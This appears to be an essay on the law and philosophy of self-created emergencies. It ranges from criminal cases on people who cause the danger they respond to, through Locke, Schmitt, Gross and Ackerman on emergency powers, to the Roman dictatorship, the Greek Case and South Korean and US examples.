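American law generally imposes no duty to rescue strangers, but it makes an exception for people who created the danger. In *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), a homeless couple had accidentally started a fire in an empty warehouse in Worcester, Massachusetts, and left without reporting it. Six firefighters died. The state's highest court allowed manslaughter charges to go ahead, applying the rule, which DeGirolami quotes, that a person who creates a grave risk of death or injury has a duty to "alleviate the danger". The Model Penal Code has a similar rule for fires. Robinson notes that a person who starts a fire commits a minor offence if he knows it is endangering lives or a substantial amount of property and does not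 take reasonable steps to put it out. Neither rule requires the person to have been at fault for starting the fire.

Alexander adds that this duty never requires a greater evil than the one it is meant to prevent. A parent must try to save his child from a runaway trolley, but he may not divert the trolley onto a track where five workers are trapped. If Alice's valve had led to a larger town, she would have had to leave it shut and answer for the deaths in the smaller one. Because she caused the danger, she has a stronger reason to act, but she may not do more harm to others than a stranger may.

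The best-known American case on paying for justified harm is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out, and the wind and waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship by letting it damage the dock.

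The shipowner had not caused the storm, so *Vincent* shows that a person can owe compensation for a justified act without having done anything wrong. But the Court's reason does not quite fit the driver, who burned the field to save other people's homes. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a San Francisco official who had ordered a house destroyed to stop a fire from spreading. A stranger who burned the field to save the town could rely on that decision. If the driver owes the farmer anything, it is because his own fault made the firebreak necessary, and he should owe it no matter who lit the firebreak.

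In *David v. Larochelle* (1936), a Massachusetts case that Robinson cites in support of his theory, a sheriff issued a man a summons without filling in his name or the time he had to appear. The man did not come to court, and the sheriff, who had not noticed the mistake, arrested him. The court held that the arrest was lawful, so the man could not recover for assault or false arrest. But the sheriff had to pay for the damage caused by his carelessness with the summons.

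The legal scholar George Fletcher proposes a compromise that goes further. A person who culpably created an emergency would keep the justification, and the only consequence would be having to pay for the harm. This works fairly well for a careless driver. But a rich man who hates his neighbour might think burning the neighbour's farm is worth the price of the crop, so Robinson's criminal liability seems necessary for someone who creates an emergency in order to do the harm.

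### Dilemmas of one's own making

Philosophers discuss a similar problem about people who cannot meet all their obligations because they did something wrong earlier. A standard example is a man who makes two promises knowing that he can keep only one. In *The Theory of Morality* (1977), Alan Donagan drew on Thomas Aquinas to argue that such cases do not show that morality is inconsistent, since the man could have met all his obligations by not making the second promise. On this view, morality would be inconsistent only if someone who had done nothing wrong could not meet all their obligations. Alice could likewise have met all her obligations by leaving the dam alone.

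In *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963), Roderick Chisholm drew attention to duties that apply only once a person has broken another duty, an idea that fits Alexander's position well. Alice ought not to breach the dam, but if she does, she ought to divert the water. Chisholm showed that such pairs of duties are hard to express in the standard formal logic of obligation, though they are easy to understand in ordinary life. A bystander can shout at Alice to open the valve without condoning the dynamite, and he can testify against her later without taking back his advice.

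It is less clear whether Alice wrongs Ben a second time when she diverts the river. For Alexander, Ben's complaint is about the breach of the dam, because Alice was right to divert the river. Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that an obligation remains even when a person has to break it to meet another. On her account, Alice still owed it to Ben not to flood his farm, even though she would have wronged the townspeople far more by doing nothing. Marcus's view is closer to that of DeGirolami, who says that when someone culpably creates an emergency, their response may still be right but lose part of its justification.

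Marcus also thought that people should arrange their lives to avoid such conflicts. That view supports holding careless people, as well as schemers, responsible for the first act. The driver who never thought about his muffler did not plan to burn anyone's field, but he could have avoided a situation in which every choice would harm someone.

### Schemes that include the second act

DeGirolami objects that Robinson separates a scheme from the act that completes it. In one of Robinson's examples, a man walks into a public meeting of a hostile group, hoping its members will attack him and give him a reason to injure them. Robinson would punish the man for going in with that intention but treat the injuries as justified self-defence. DeGirolami replies that walking into a public meeting is not a crime, and that the man is guilty because he meant to injure people and then did so, which is the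 part Robinson calls justified. DeGirolami would rather say that the man was never really acting in self-defence.

Robinson answers that many lawful acts become criminal when done with a certain intention. A man who carries tools may be guilty of attempted burglary if he means to use them to break into a house. Robinson also opposes convicting the schemer only of an attempt, because any criminal could then reduce his punishment by arranging a justification first. The man who lit the forest caused the loss of both the forest and the farm, and he is fully liable for both.

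In the firebreak case, then, separating the two acts need not reduce the punishment. The remaining objection is that the farm's owner will hear a court call its burning justified. He may well resent that, but if the burning were unjustified, he would be entitled to stop it with his shotgun.

The objection is more serious where every step looks lawful, and the view's two defenders disagree about such cases. Robinson counts the vigilante in *Death Wish* as a grand schemer. Alexander imagines that the vigilante's gun jams as the muggers attack, and he thinks a bystander who knew the vigilante's plan could shoot the muggers because they are more culpable than the vigilante. He concludes that the vigilante could have shot them too. The vigilante could then be blamed only for deciding to go out looking for muggers, and Alexander says merely that this was "perhaps" culpable. If it was not, the vigilante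 planned and carried out several killings without committing a crime. Judging the two acts separately does not settle such cases without an account of when it is wrong to set up a justified act. Ferzan's theory of forfeiture is one attempt at such an account.

Some people form the scheme only after the danger exists. The driver may start the forest fire by accident, notice it heading towards his enemy's farm, and decide not to call the fire brigade while the fire is still small. He had no bad intention when he set out, but he had a duty to deal with the fire and broke it to get the farm burned. A court can therefore treat his failure to call as the culpable earlier conduct. Alexander reasons similarly about a woman who sends a man a false death threat by letter so that he will draw his gun when they meet and she can shoot him first. Alexander blames her both for sending the letter and for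 not telling the man afterwards that it was a hoax.

The case is harder if the second act is itself wrong. Suppose Al goes to a bar where he knows Bill drinks, aware that he might lose his temper and kill Bill. In *Culpably Creating the Conditions of Justified Acts*, Alexander doubts that Al is culpable merely for risking his own later bad choice. Al's estimate of the risk may fall when Bill apologises and rise when Bill smirks, and it is hard to say which estimate should count. Such risks are also common in everyday life. Alexander quotes the philosopher George Sher, who says he runs one whenever he attends a meeting with a particularly irritating colleague. If Alexander is right, a person who creates an emergency and then responds with far more force than it requires should answer for the excessive response directly, because no justification covers it.

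### Creators who escape punishment

Defenders of this view allow the response and rely on a court to deal with the first act later, but in some cases no court ever will. One reason is that the first act may not be a crime. In *Fain v. Commonwealth* (1879), a man prone to violence when woken fell asleep armed in the public room of a hotel, and he killed a person while still unconscious. The Kentucky court thought he deserved some punishment for going to sleep there armed, but it knew of no law that provided for it. Robinson's draft statute would close this gap by letting a jury convict him of reckless homicide if he knew the risk when he fell asleep.

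Problems of proof are harder to fix by statute. Under Robinson's theory, jurors have to decide what the driver was thinking, when he set out, about an event that had not yet happened. Robinson concedes that this is complicated, and cites a study in which jurors understood only about 53 per cent of their instructions individually and about 63 per cent when they worked together. A grand schemer who can blame the fire on an old muffler might be acquitted of everything, because the firebreak was justified and nobody can prove the scheme. DeGirolami's rule is easier for prosecutors to use, since they would need to prove only that the man had started the forest fire through a reckless or deliberate crime. But it can allow courts to convict people of burning a field when they had never imagined that a field would burn.

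Other people who create emergencies escape liability because they die, flee or control the prosecutors. A contribution bar has the same weakness if courts apply it only at a criminal trial, since a minister who can prevent a prosecution for provoking a riot can probably prevent one for the curfew too. But if a court reviews the curfew while the minister is still in office, a bar would allow it to strike the curfew down because he had provoked the riot. Under Robinson's approach, the court would uphold a curfew that prevented greater harm, and the minister would face no consequences unless a later government prosecuted him. Compensation is easier to obtain in such cases because the state can pay it without anyone proving what the minister intended. However, the money would come from taxpayers, including the people he had confined to their homes.

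## The view that public danger overrides the question of who caused it

Most of the people endangered by a riot did nothing to start it. If a curfew is the only way to stop the killing, and a court strikes it down because the minister's police provoked the riot, local shopkeepers suffer for the minister's misconduct while he is safe at home. Citizens of a bad government would then have less protection than citizens of a good one, although they are more likely to need it.

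A commission might also take months to establish whether the police or the crowd struck first, when a curfew is needed that night. A government's opponents can nearly always claim that it contributed to the emergency, and they will often be right, because most governments have neglected a flood wall or mishandled a grievance. If emergency measures were valid only when the government was blameless, nobody could safely rely on them, including the officers who have to enforce them.

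An international commission took a similar view of Venezuela in 1905. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes how Venezuela had given a French company a mining and transport concession on disputed land, which created a risk of war with Colombia. The commission called the grant a "grave error" but still accepted what was in substance a plea of necessity. A century later, when Germany's Constitutional Court considered Argentina's unpaid debts, Judge Lübbe-Wolff argued in dissent that a state's duties to protect its citizens' life and health generally come before paying creditors on time. Manton agrees that such interests outweigh financial ones, but notes that a state must still meet the other conditions of necessity before it can rely on the plea.

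Writers who put public danger ahead of the question of who caused it have defended quite different things: a ruler's power to break the law, a definition of sovereignty, a rule of judicial deference, and permission to do something that remains wrong.

### Locke's prerogative

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) uses an example much like Robinson's, in which someone pulls down an innocent man's house to stop a fire next door. Locke thought that a ruler must sometimes act without legal authority, or even against the law. He called this power prerogative and defined it as "nothing but the power of doing public good without a rule". He argued that legislators cannot foresee every accident, that they are not always in session, and that an assembly is usually too large to act quickly. When strict obedience to a law would do harm, he thought the law should give way to the more basic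 rule of preserving as many members of society as possible.

Locke does not discuss a ruler who started the fire himself. His test is whether the use of prerogative tends to the people's good or to their hurt. If the test applies only to pulling down a house to stop the fire, the ruler's earlier carelessness is irrelevant. A ruler who caused the danger on purpose has a weaker case, because Locke denies that anyone can have a prerogative to promote an interest distinct from the public's. He adds, in a passage reproduced in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15*, that power given on trust for a purpose is limited by that purpose.

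The difficult case is a ruler who starts a fire to extend his powers, then fights it competently and saves the street. Pulling down a house to stop the fire was good for the public. But Locke also says that the English let their best princes act against the law because they saw "the whole tendency of their actions" to be the public good. That wider standard covers all of the ruler's conduct, so the arson counts against him. It also fits better with the idea of a trust, since a trustee who burns down part of the estate cannot defend himself by showing how well he saved the rest.

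Locke's remedy is much weaker than his principle. If the ruler controls when the legislature meets, Locke thinks no judge on earth can settle a dispute between them, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", meaning revolt. He expected people to revolt only when the harm was great enough for most of them to feel it. The threat of revolt may therefore restrain a tyrant, but it will do little about a minister who provoked one riot.

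### Schmitt's sovereign

The German jurist Carl Schmitt began the first chapter of his *Political Theology* (1922) with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." By "the exception" he meant a danger so extreme that no law can describe it in advance. He argued that a constitution can at most specify who may act. If nobody can check that person, he is the sovereign. He decides whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it, and he may suspend the entire legal order. Schmitt reasoned that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and someone has to decide whether conditions are normal.

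Schmitt does not ask in the chapter who caused the exception, and his definition leaves little room for the question. If a ruler has the final word on whether an emergency exists, nobody else has the authority to find that he manufactured it. However, Schmitt was describing who holds power. His account might explain how a minister could provoke a riot and get away with it, but it doesn't show that the minister was entitled to impose the curfew.

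Schmitt took his argument against sharing the decision from the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin. Bodin thought it absurd that a prince must consult a senate or the people before suspending a law, because sovereignty would then pass back and forth between them. Yet Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution divided the decision, since the president declared the exception and parliament could demand at any time that he end it. Schmitt regarded such arrangements as an attempt to suppress the question of sovereignty, and he pointed out that the powers granted by Article 48 were unlimited.

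According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, Schmitt made the broader claim that no legal order can function without a sovereign authority. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that the sovereign must be the official who caused the crisis, or that he must decide alone in crises short of the most extreme. Schmitt himself noted that not every police measure or emergency decree is an exception in his sense. The theory also offers little protection against a sovereign with bad aims. In 1932 Schmitt wanted President Hindenburg to use his full powers to save the republic, but from 1933 to 1936 Schmitt supported the Nazi government that had destroyed it.

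### Deference to the executive

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a narrower claim, about which branch of government to trust. *Accommodating Emergencies* (Posner and Vermeule, 2003) criticises the "strict" view that constitutional rules should not relax during an emergency. Their later book, *Terror in the Balance*, argues that courts and Congress should largely defer to the president in wartime and emergencies. A blog post, *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, summarises their reasons. They argue that the executive, on average, makes better security decisions than judges or legislators, and can act faster. Even when the executive makes a mistake, they argue, attempts by judges or legislators to correct it are unlikely, on average, to improve matters.

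This is an argument from averages, so one bad government does not refute it. If judges are often wrong when they suspect that a minister's police started a riot, more people may be safer when judges do not act on such suspicions. But causing a crisis is evidence about a government's competence or aims. A government whose policies ruined the banks may not understand banking. Defenders can reply that it probably still understands banking better than a court does. That reply works for blunders, but not for manufactured emergencies, where the government's aims are the problem and its expertise makes it more dangerous. A review of the book in The American Conservative attacks it for assuming that presidents' national-security motives will be pure.

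Posner and Vermeule do answer two common objections to their view. One is that emergency powers work like a ratchet, expanding in each crisis and never fully receding. The other is that frightened officials make bad decisions. Both concern what governments do once an emergency has begun, so neither fits a minister who stages a riot. He isn't frightened, and he wanted the powers before there was any emergency. Bradley (2013) comes closer to this case by noting the concern that a government may exploit a perceived emergency to increase its power.

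Others would have judges examine the facts. *Holmes on Emergencies* attributes to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes the view that whether an emergency exists or has ended is a question of fact. Judges would treat officials' claims as important information but make the final decision themselves. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, proposes that judges stop deferring to officials whenever there is reason to believe that the officials are lying about an emergency or grossly exaggerating it. According to The Dispatch, American courts have mostly rejected President Trump's claim that he may define an "invasion", but have often been too ready to accept his word that one has occurred.

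Reviewing the facts in this way would expose an emergency that doesn't exist, but it would not necessarily help with one that officials caused. The essay's title refers to dangers that officials invent or inflate, whereas the minister's riot is real, and a judge who asks only whether there is a riot will find one. To account for his role, she would also have to ask how the riot began. That is usually harder to establish than whether shops are burning, so Posner and Vermeule's doubts about judges apply more strongly.

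### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer sets a far higher threshold. His main example in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the British bombing of German cities. Walzer thought that deliberately killing civilians violated their rights, but that Britain could do it while a Nazi victory seemed close and there was no other way to prevent it. He called this a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Churchill. The danger had to be imminent and of a kind far worse than an ordinary military defeat. The permission ended once Germany was no longer likely to win, although most of the bombing was still to come. Walzer held that the killing was wrong even while it was permitted, and that the leaders who ordered it were guilty of that wrong.

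Walzer had made a related argument about "dirty hands" in politics. The legal scholar Oren Gross explains in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that Walzer's moral politician does what is needed to save the nation and openly admits that it was morally wrong, whereas an immoral one pretends his hands are clean. Neither can call the act justified in the sense lawyers use for necessity.

If a government starts a reckless war against a murderous enemy and is about to lose, its people face the same massacre as if the enemy had attacked first. Walzer's permission rests on what threatens the community, so it seems to hold even when the government is at fault. But the leaders would have to answer for both the war and the forbidden means they used to escape its consequences. Because Walzer never treats the use of those means as innocent, he can allow for the leaders' fault in starting the war more easily than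 Locke can. He does not say whether those leaders should be the ones to act if others could replace them in time. His account also has little to offer the minister with the curfew, since a riot is nowhere near a supreme emergency.

### Breaking the law openly

Writing shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Gross doubted that officials facing a grave threat would obey rules that stood in their way. He also feared that if courts and legislatures loosened the law for an emergency, it would stay loosened afterward. Under his Extra-Legal Measures model, the rules do not change. An official who believes that saving the public requires breaking them does so, discloses it, and leaves the public to decide whether to approve.

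He illustrates this with the ticking bomb case. The ban on torture remains absolute, so an interrogator who tortures the suspect breaks the law and has to say so. She may then lose her job, face prosecution or be sued. Or prosecutors may decide not to charge her, a jury may acquit her, or the legislature may pass a law protecting her from liability. If an elected leader gave the order, voters may re-elect him after a campaign in which torture was a major issue. Such approval does not necessarily make the torture legal, and the victim may still be able to get compensation.

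The model depends on separating two questions: what to do, and whether any available course is free of serious wrongdoing. Gross takes the second question from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and objects that Locke lets the answer to the first settle it. Locke assumes that the public has agreed in advance to whatever the ruler does for its good, while Gross wants an explicit decision about each act afterward. Gross explains that officials cannot be sure of approval, which makes breaking the law riskier for them. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin 2009) distinguishes the model from political realism, another theory that allows action outside the law. Some realists regard law as irrelevant in a violent crisis, whereas Gross wants officials to remain answerable to it.

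His clearest historical example is *Little v. Barreme* (1804). During hostilities with France, Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them. Captain George Little seized a Danish ship that had left a French port, and the Supreme Court made him pay damages because a presidential order could not make the seizure lawful. Congress later approved his conduct by reimbursing him, but he had acted without any assurance that it would.

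### Could the public take the official's own part into account?

Ratification is better suited to self-created emergencies than the other versions, because the legislature judges one official's conduct afterwards and can ask how the emergency arose. According to the historian Lucius Wilmerding, whom Gross quotes, early American statesmen thought Congress should approve an officer's illegal act if a full investigation showed that he had acted honestly and under the urgent necessity he claimed. If he had acted from malice or resentment, Congress could let him suffer the consequences. An officer who created the necessity in order to use it would hardly have acted honestly.

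Carelessness is harder to judge, but a legislature has more options than a criminal court, which must choose between conviction and acquittal. It could protect the constables who enforced the curfew but not the minister. It could also approve the curfew and insist that he resign or be prosecuted for provoking the riot. This would resemble Robinson's approach, which judges the first and second acts separately.

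Gross requires officials to disclose what they did and why, but in practice they could do this without explaining how the emergency began, and those who caused it have the strongest reason to leave that out. Even officials with less to hide have not always been open. Thomas Jefferson believed that he had no constitutional power to buy Louisiana in 1803 and wrote that Congress would have to ratify the purchase, but he wrote this in a private letter.

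The public may also ratify an official's actions because the official is popular. In 1815 a judge in New Orleans fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for contempt, after Jackson ignored a court order and imprisoned the judge. President Madison refused to approve what Jackson had done. Congress repaid the fine with interest 29 years later, when Jackson had served two terms as president. An election is an even cruder test, since people vote on many things at once. Voters who feel a curfew saved them may not want to hear who started the riot, especially if the police enforced the curfew mainly in someone else's neighbourhood. For ratification to deter manufactured emergencies, Gross's model would need an independent inquiry into the cause, completed before the vote.

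### From "someone must respond" to "this official may respond"

The danger on the burning street is a good reason for someone to stop the riot, but it does not by itself show that this minister may impose a curfew whenever he finds one necessary. Perhaps a deputy or a regional governor could act instead. A judge might be able to check the minister's account of the danger within a day, or extra police from the next city might be enough without a curfew.

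Because of his role in the riot, the minister has a motive to exaggerate the danger. A serious enough riot makes the police look better, and a curfew would keep journalists and witnesses off the streets. He may still be right about the danger, but his word deserves less weight than that of an official who had no part in the riot. The innocence of the people at risk does not settle the matter in his favour either, because a curfew confines the same innocent shopkeepers, just as the house that Locke would pull down belongs to an innocent man. The shopkeepers have a claim to whatever protects them best, which sometimes includes protection from the minister.

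Defenders reply that often nobody else can act in time. Jefferson faced this problem after a British warship attacked the American frigate *Chesapeake* in 1807, while Congress was in recess. Gross recounts that he bought munitions without congressional approval, then asked Congress to approve the spending, explaining that waiting would have lost opportunities that might not return. If only the minister can order police onto the street tonight, forbidding him because of what he did yesterday would be cruel to the shopkeepers. He may also have to act on his own finding, since there is no time to obtain another.

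The argument from public danger justifies only measures that cannot wait, and it weakens as soon as someone else can act. Locke himself wrote that the ruler's discretion lasts until the legislature can conveniently assemble. Legislatures can assemble quickly, as in December 2024, when South Korea's National Assembly voted against President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law within hours. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman would let a president act alone briefly, but then require repeated votes by growing majorities to extend the emergency powers.

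Sometimes only the minister can act because he has prevented others from acting, for instance by sending parliament home before the riot. Like Cohen's kidnapper, he is then relying on a fact that is true only because of him. His curfew may still be necessary that night. But the danger gives him no reason to keep parliament away the next morning, or to use powers that the riot does not require.

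## The view that whoever created the threat must not declare the emergency

If a minister's police provoked a riot, someone other than the minister could decide whether it calls for emergency powers. The police could still enforce a curfew, but the minister would not decide when it began or ended. This follows from the old rule that nobody should be a judge in his own cause. James Madison wrote in *Federalist No. 10* (1787) that a man's interest would bias his judgment and might well corrupt his integrity.

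The rule has a practical advantage over a contribution bar, which a court cannot apply until it knows who caused the riot. A constitution can take the decision to declare an emergency away from whoever will use the powers, and it can do this in every case, before anyone knows the cause. A minister then has less reason to start a riot, because he can't count on getting the powers he wants. The shopkeepers can still have their curfew if somebody else agrees they need it.

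Schmitt would have replied that whoever decides whether there is an emergency is the real sovereign. Defenders of the restriction can treat his point as a reason to divide the decision among several people.

### The Roman dictator

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic separated the power to declare an emergency from the power to act on it. Two consuls normally shared the highest office for a year. In a crisis the Senate would ask one of them to name a dictator, who then outranked them both. By custom the consul named someone other than himself. The dictator received a specific task, such as fighting a war, putting down sedition or holding elections. He served for at most six months, and the Romans expected him to resign once he finished the task. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and gave up the office on the sixteenth day.

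The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter drew a general lesson from Rome and several modern states in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He argued that the people who will hold emergency powers should never decide to begin the emergency, and should not decide when it ends either.

A consul who picked a fight with a neighbouring city to enlarge his own powers would therefore have ended up with a superior, though he could still choose who it was. In 249 BC the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher lost most of a Roman fleet at Drepana, in Sicily. When the Senate told him to name a dictator, he chose one of his own underlings, Claudius Glicia, apparently as an insult. Glicia had to step down. Ninety years earlier, a consul quarrelling with the Senate had named his fellow consul as dictator. In both cases the Senate tried to take control of a crisis away from a consul but let him choose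 his replacement.

The Senate was not always neutral either. Livy reports that in 461 BC the tribunes, who represented the common people, accused the patricians of staging a war scare to get the people out of the city and block a reform. Whether or not they were right, the rule did not protect them, because the Senate, which they suspected of inventing the emergency, would also be the body asking for a dictator.

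The system finally failed when the man who wanted to be dictator controlled those who could appoint him. In 82 BC Sulla had just won a civil war that he had helped to start by marching on Rome. He wrote to the official in charge of the state, recommending a dictator with no fixed term, and offered to take the post himself. A formal vote followed, but with his army outside the city, Sulla had little reason to worry about the result.

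### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman adapted this separation to terrorist attacks in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). He proposed that a president should act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter, which he thought should take about a week if it is already in session. A simple majority could then approve emergency powers for two months. The first two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the vote, the second 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. In a Senate of 100 members, 21 could therefore end the emergency after about six months by voting against another extension.

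Ackerman modelled this partly on South Africa's constitution, which requires a 60 per cent vote for any extension after the first. He also wanted opposition parties to hold a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the president's critics could see the government's information before they voted.

Ackerman would have required the president to find a large majority, but American law does almost the reverse. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency and can renew it each year. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice his opponents need two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 President Trump vetoed a resolution against his emergency at the Mexican border, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell short of two-thirds.

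His scheme doesn't mention the cause of the emergency, but it still suits self-created emergencies fairly well. Evidence about how a crisis began usually comes out slowly, through leaks, inquiries and trials. A legislature that has to vote every two months can consider whatever has emerged since the last vote, and as the threshold rises, fewer votes against are needed to end the powers. If journalists show in the fourth month that the police started the riot, the minister needs 70 per cent of the legislature to extend the powers despite that evidence.

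The scheme is weakest at the start. The government's own party can often supply a simple majority, and two months is long enough to rig an election or jail an opposition. Frightened legislators may also easily meet the higher thresholds. Six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, by 98 to 1 in the Senate and 357 to 66 in the House, both majorities of more than 80 per cent. A government willing to manufacture one emergency could also manufacture another when the first is about to lapse, and argue that the new danger means it needs only a simple majority again.

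But if the danger is real and lasting, 21 senators could withdraw powers that the public still needs, perhaps out of anger at how the crisis began. The shopkeepers would then still suffer for the government's misconduct, but six months later.

### Derogation and the Greek Case

A government that controls its own legislature may still have to answer to other governments. Human rights treaties let a state suspend some rights in an emergency through a procedure called derogation. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows this "in time of public emergency which threatens the life of the nation", if the state has officially proclaimed the emergency. The measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires, be consistent with the state's other duties under international law, and not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. The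 state must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it is suspending and why. It may not suspend certain rights even in an emergency, including the right to life and freedom from torture.

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights is similar. It covers war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and states notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Under both treaties, the government decides first, and an outside body can review its decision. Neither article mentions who caused the emergency.

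The best-known test came from Greece, where army officers seized power on 21 April 1967, a few weeks before an election, and suspended much of the constitution. They told the Council of Europe that they were derogating from the Convention. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against them. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time examined complaints before they could reach the Court, took evidence on whether the emergency had existed.

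In its 1969 report on the *Greek Case*, the Commission set out four conditions for an emergency. It had to be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, threaten the continued organised life of the community, and be exceptional, meaning that the restrictions the Convention permits in normal times were plainly inadequate. The officers had pointed to a communist plot, a constitutional crisis, and strikes and street violence. A majority of the Commission found no proof in the evidence that the communists were about to take over by force. Some evidence suggested that the communists had not been planning a takeover and that neither the army nor the police had seriously expected one. The majority also concluded that the police could have dealt with the unrest using their ordinary powers.

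The Commission therefore never had to decide whether a government could rely on an emergency it had caused. An invented emergency would fail its four conditions, but a real uprising that the government had secretly provoked might satisfy all of them. The requirement that measures be strictly necessary is more likely to stop such a government, because if it could end the uprising by calling off its provocateurs, it doesn't need to suspend anyone's rights. As with Cohen's kidnapper, the answer depends on whether the government still controls the threat it cites.

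The report also came two and a half years after the coup and did not remove the officers from power. Greece withdrew from the Council of Europe in December 1969, when it was about to be suspended, and the regime lasted until 1974.

### Yoon Suk Yeol and the drones over Pyongyang

The findings of two South Korean courts put former President Yoon Suk Yeol close to Robinson's grand schemer. In October 2024 North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang three times to drop propaganda leaflets. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, issued a vague denial, and his ministry then said it could neither confirm nor deny the claim. Tensions rose sharply but the two armies did not clash, according to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026).

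Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December. The constitution allows this in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency. In a televised address, he accused liberal lawmakers of being "anti-state" forces who sympathised with North Korea and complained that the opposition had impeached senior officials and cut his budget. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to end martial law. The constitution required him to comply, and martial law ended after about six hours. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

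Prosecutors later charged him over the drones. On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted him of benefiting the enemy and abuse of power, and sentenced him to 30 years in prison. It found that he and his co-defendants had hoped to provoke a local armed conflict, or at least a security crisis, so as to create the conditions for martial law. The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon sentenced to 30 years in prison in drone infiltration case* (2026) reports that the defence minister also received 30 years, five more than prosecutors had asked for. The head of military counterintelligence received 15 years, and the commander of the drone unit received a suspended sentence.

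According to *'Deployment of drones over Pyongyang' Yoon Suk-yeol sentenced to 30 years* (Choi 2026, in translation), the judges said that Yoon and Kim had "deliberately created an emergency" to use a power the law reserves for military necessity. They also accused the two men of using soldiers for private ends and betraying the trust of their offices. This is close to Locke's point that power given on trust is limited by its purpose.

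Yoon denied wrongdoing. His lawyers called the drone flights a legitimate act of self-defence in response to the thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had sent into the South earlier in 2024. They also argued that he had neither ordered the flights nor approved them afterwards, and that the operation had nothing to do with martial law (Vaid, 2026, *South Korea's Yoon gets 30 years for sending drones north*).

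North Korea had sent balloons, so the defence was not frivolous. If the flights were only retaliation, North Korea had started the exchange, and Yoon had at most made a tense situation worse. But a government can retaliate and look for a pretext at the same time, and both would look much the same to North Korea. The court therefore had to decide the purpose of the flights. It rejected the claim of self-defence because it found that they were meant to prepare for martial law.

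Yoon's lawyers appealed within hours. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut his sentence and Kim's to 23 years. It read the crime of benefiting the enemy more narrowly, as requiring actual damage to the country's military interests. But it kept the central finding that Yoon had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law, and called the attempt to provoke North Korea "highly reprehensible", according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). In *尹锡悦涉“无人机事件”案二审被判有期徒刑23年*, 张 and 孙 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that the court acquitted Yoon on part of the case but upheld a conviction for benefiting the enemy because it found that the operation had harmed military interests in several ways.

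A separate case concerns the declaration itself. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and the High Court is due to rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027. He told the High Court that he had declared martial law to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). This is an odd defence, because martial law is meant for war and similar emergencies, and warning the opposition is a political aim.

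South Korea has therefore prosecuted the creation of the threat separately from the declaration of the emergency, much as Robinson would. But neither charge in the drone case was for manufacturing an emergency. Under the High Court's narrower reading, a president who provoked a neighbour without damaging his own country's military interests could not be guilty of benefiting the enemy, so only the charge of abuse of power would remain.

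The Assembly's vote was the safeguard that stopped Yoon on the night, and it worked even though no court had yet established what the drones were for. Lawmakers only had to see that there was no war. The courts took another eighteen months to reach a verdict on the flights.

### The National Guard in Illinois

Governments more often contribute to unrest through heavy-handed policing than through a secret plan, and the two sides then usually dispute both what caused the unrest and whether there is an emergency at all. On 4 October 2025 President Trump ordered National Guard troops into Illinois over the governor's objection, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *State of Illinois and the City of Chicago v. Donald J. Trump* (2025). State governors normally command the Guard. Protesters had been gathering outside an immigration processing centre in Broadview, near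 Chicago, and the administration said federal officers and property needed protection.

Illinois and Chicago sued, and Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on 9 October. She said in court that sending the Guard to Broadview or anywhere else in Illinois would "only add fuel to the fire the defendants themselves have started", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Troop Deployment to Chicago Blocked for Now by Judge*. She noted that people had held weekly prayer vigils outside the centre for 19 years without incident. WMBD Radio reported that she thought most of the evidence pointed to federal agents, not protesters, as having set off the violence, and that the agents had used chemicals and nonlethal rounds on crowds as small as ten people. Her written opinion, quoted in Common Dreams' *Judge Shuts Down Trump's Chicago Troop Deployment*, concluded that the defendants' "perceptions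 are not reliable".

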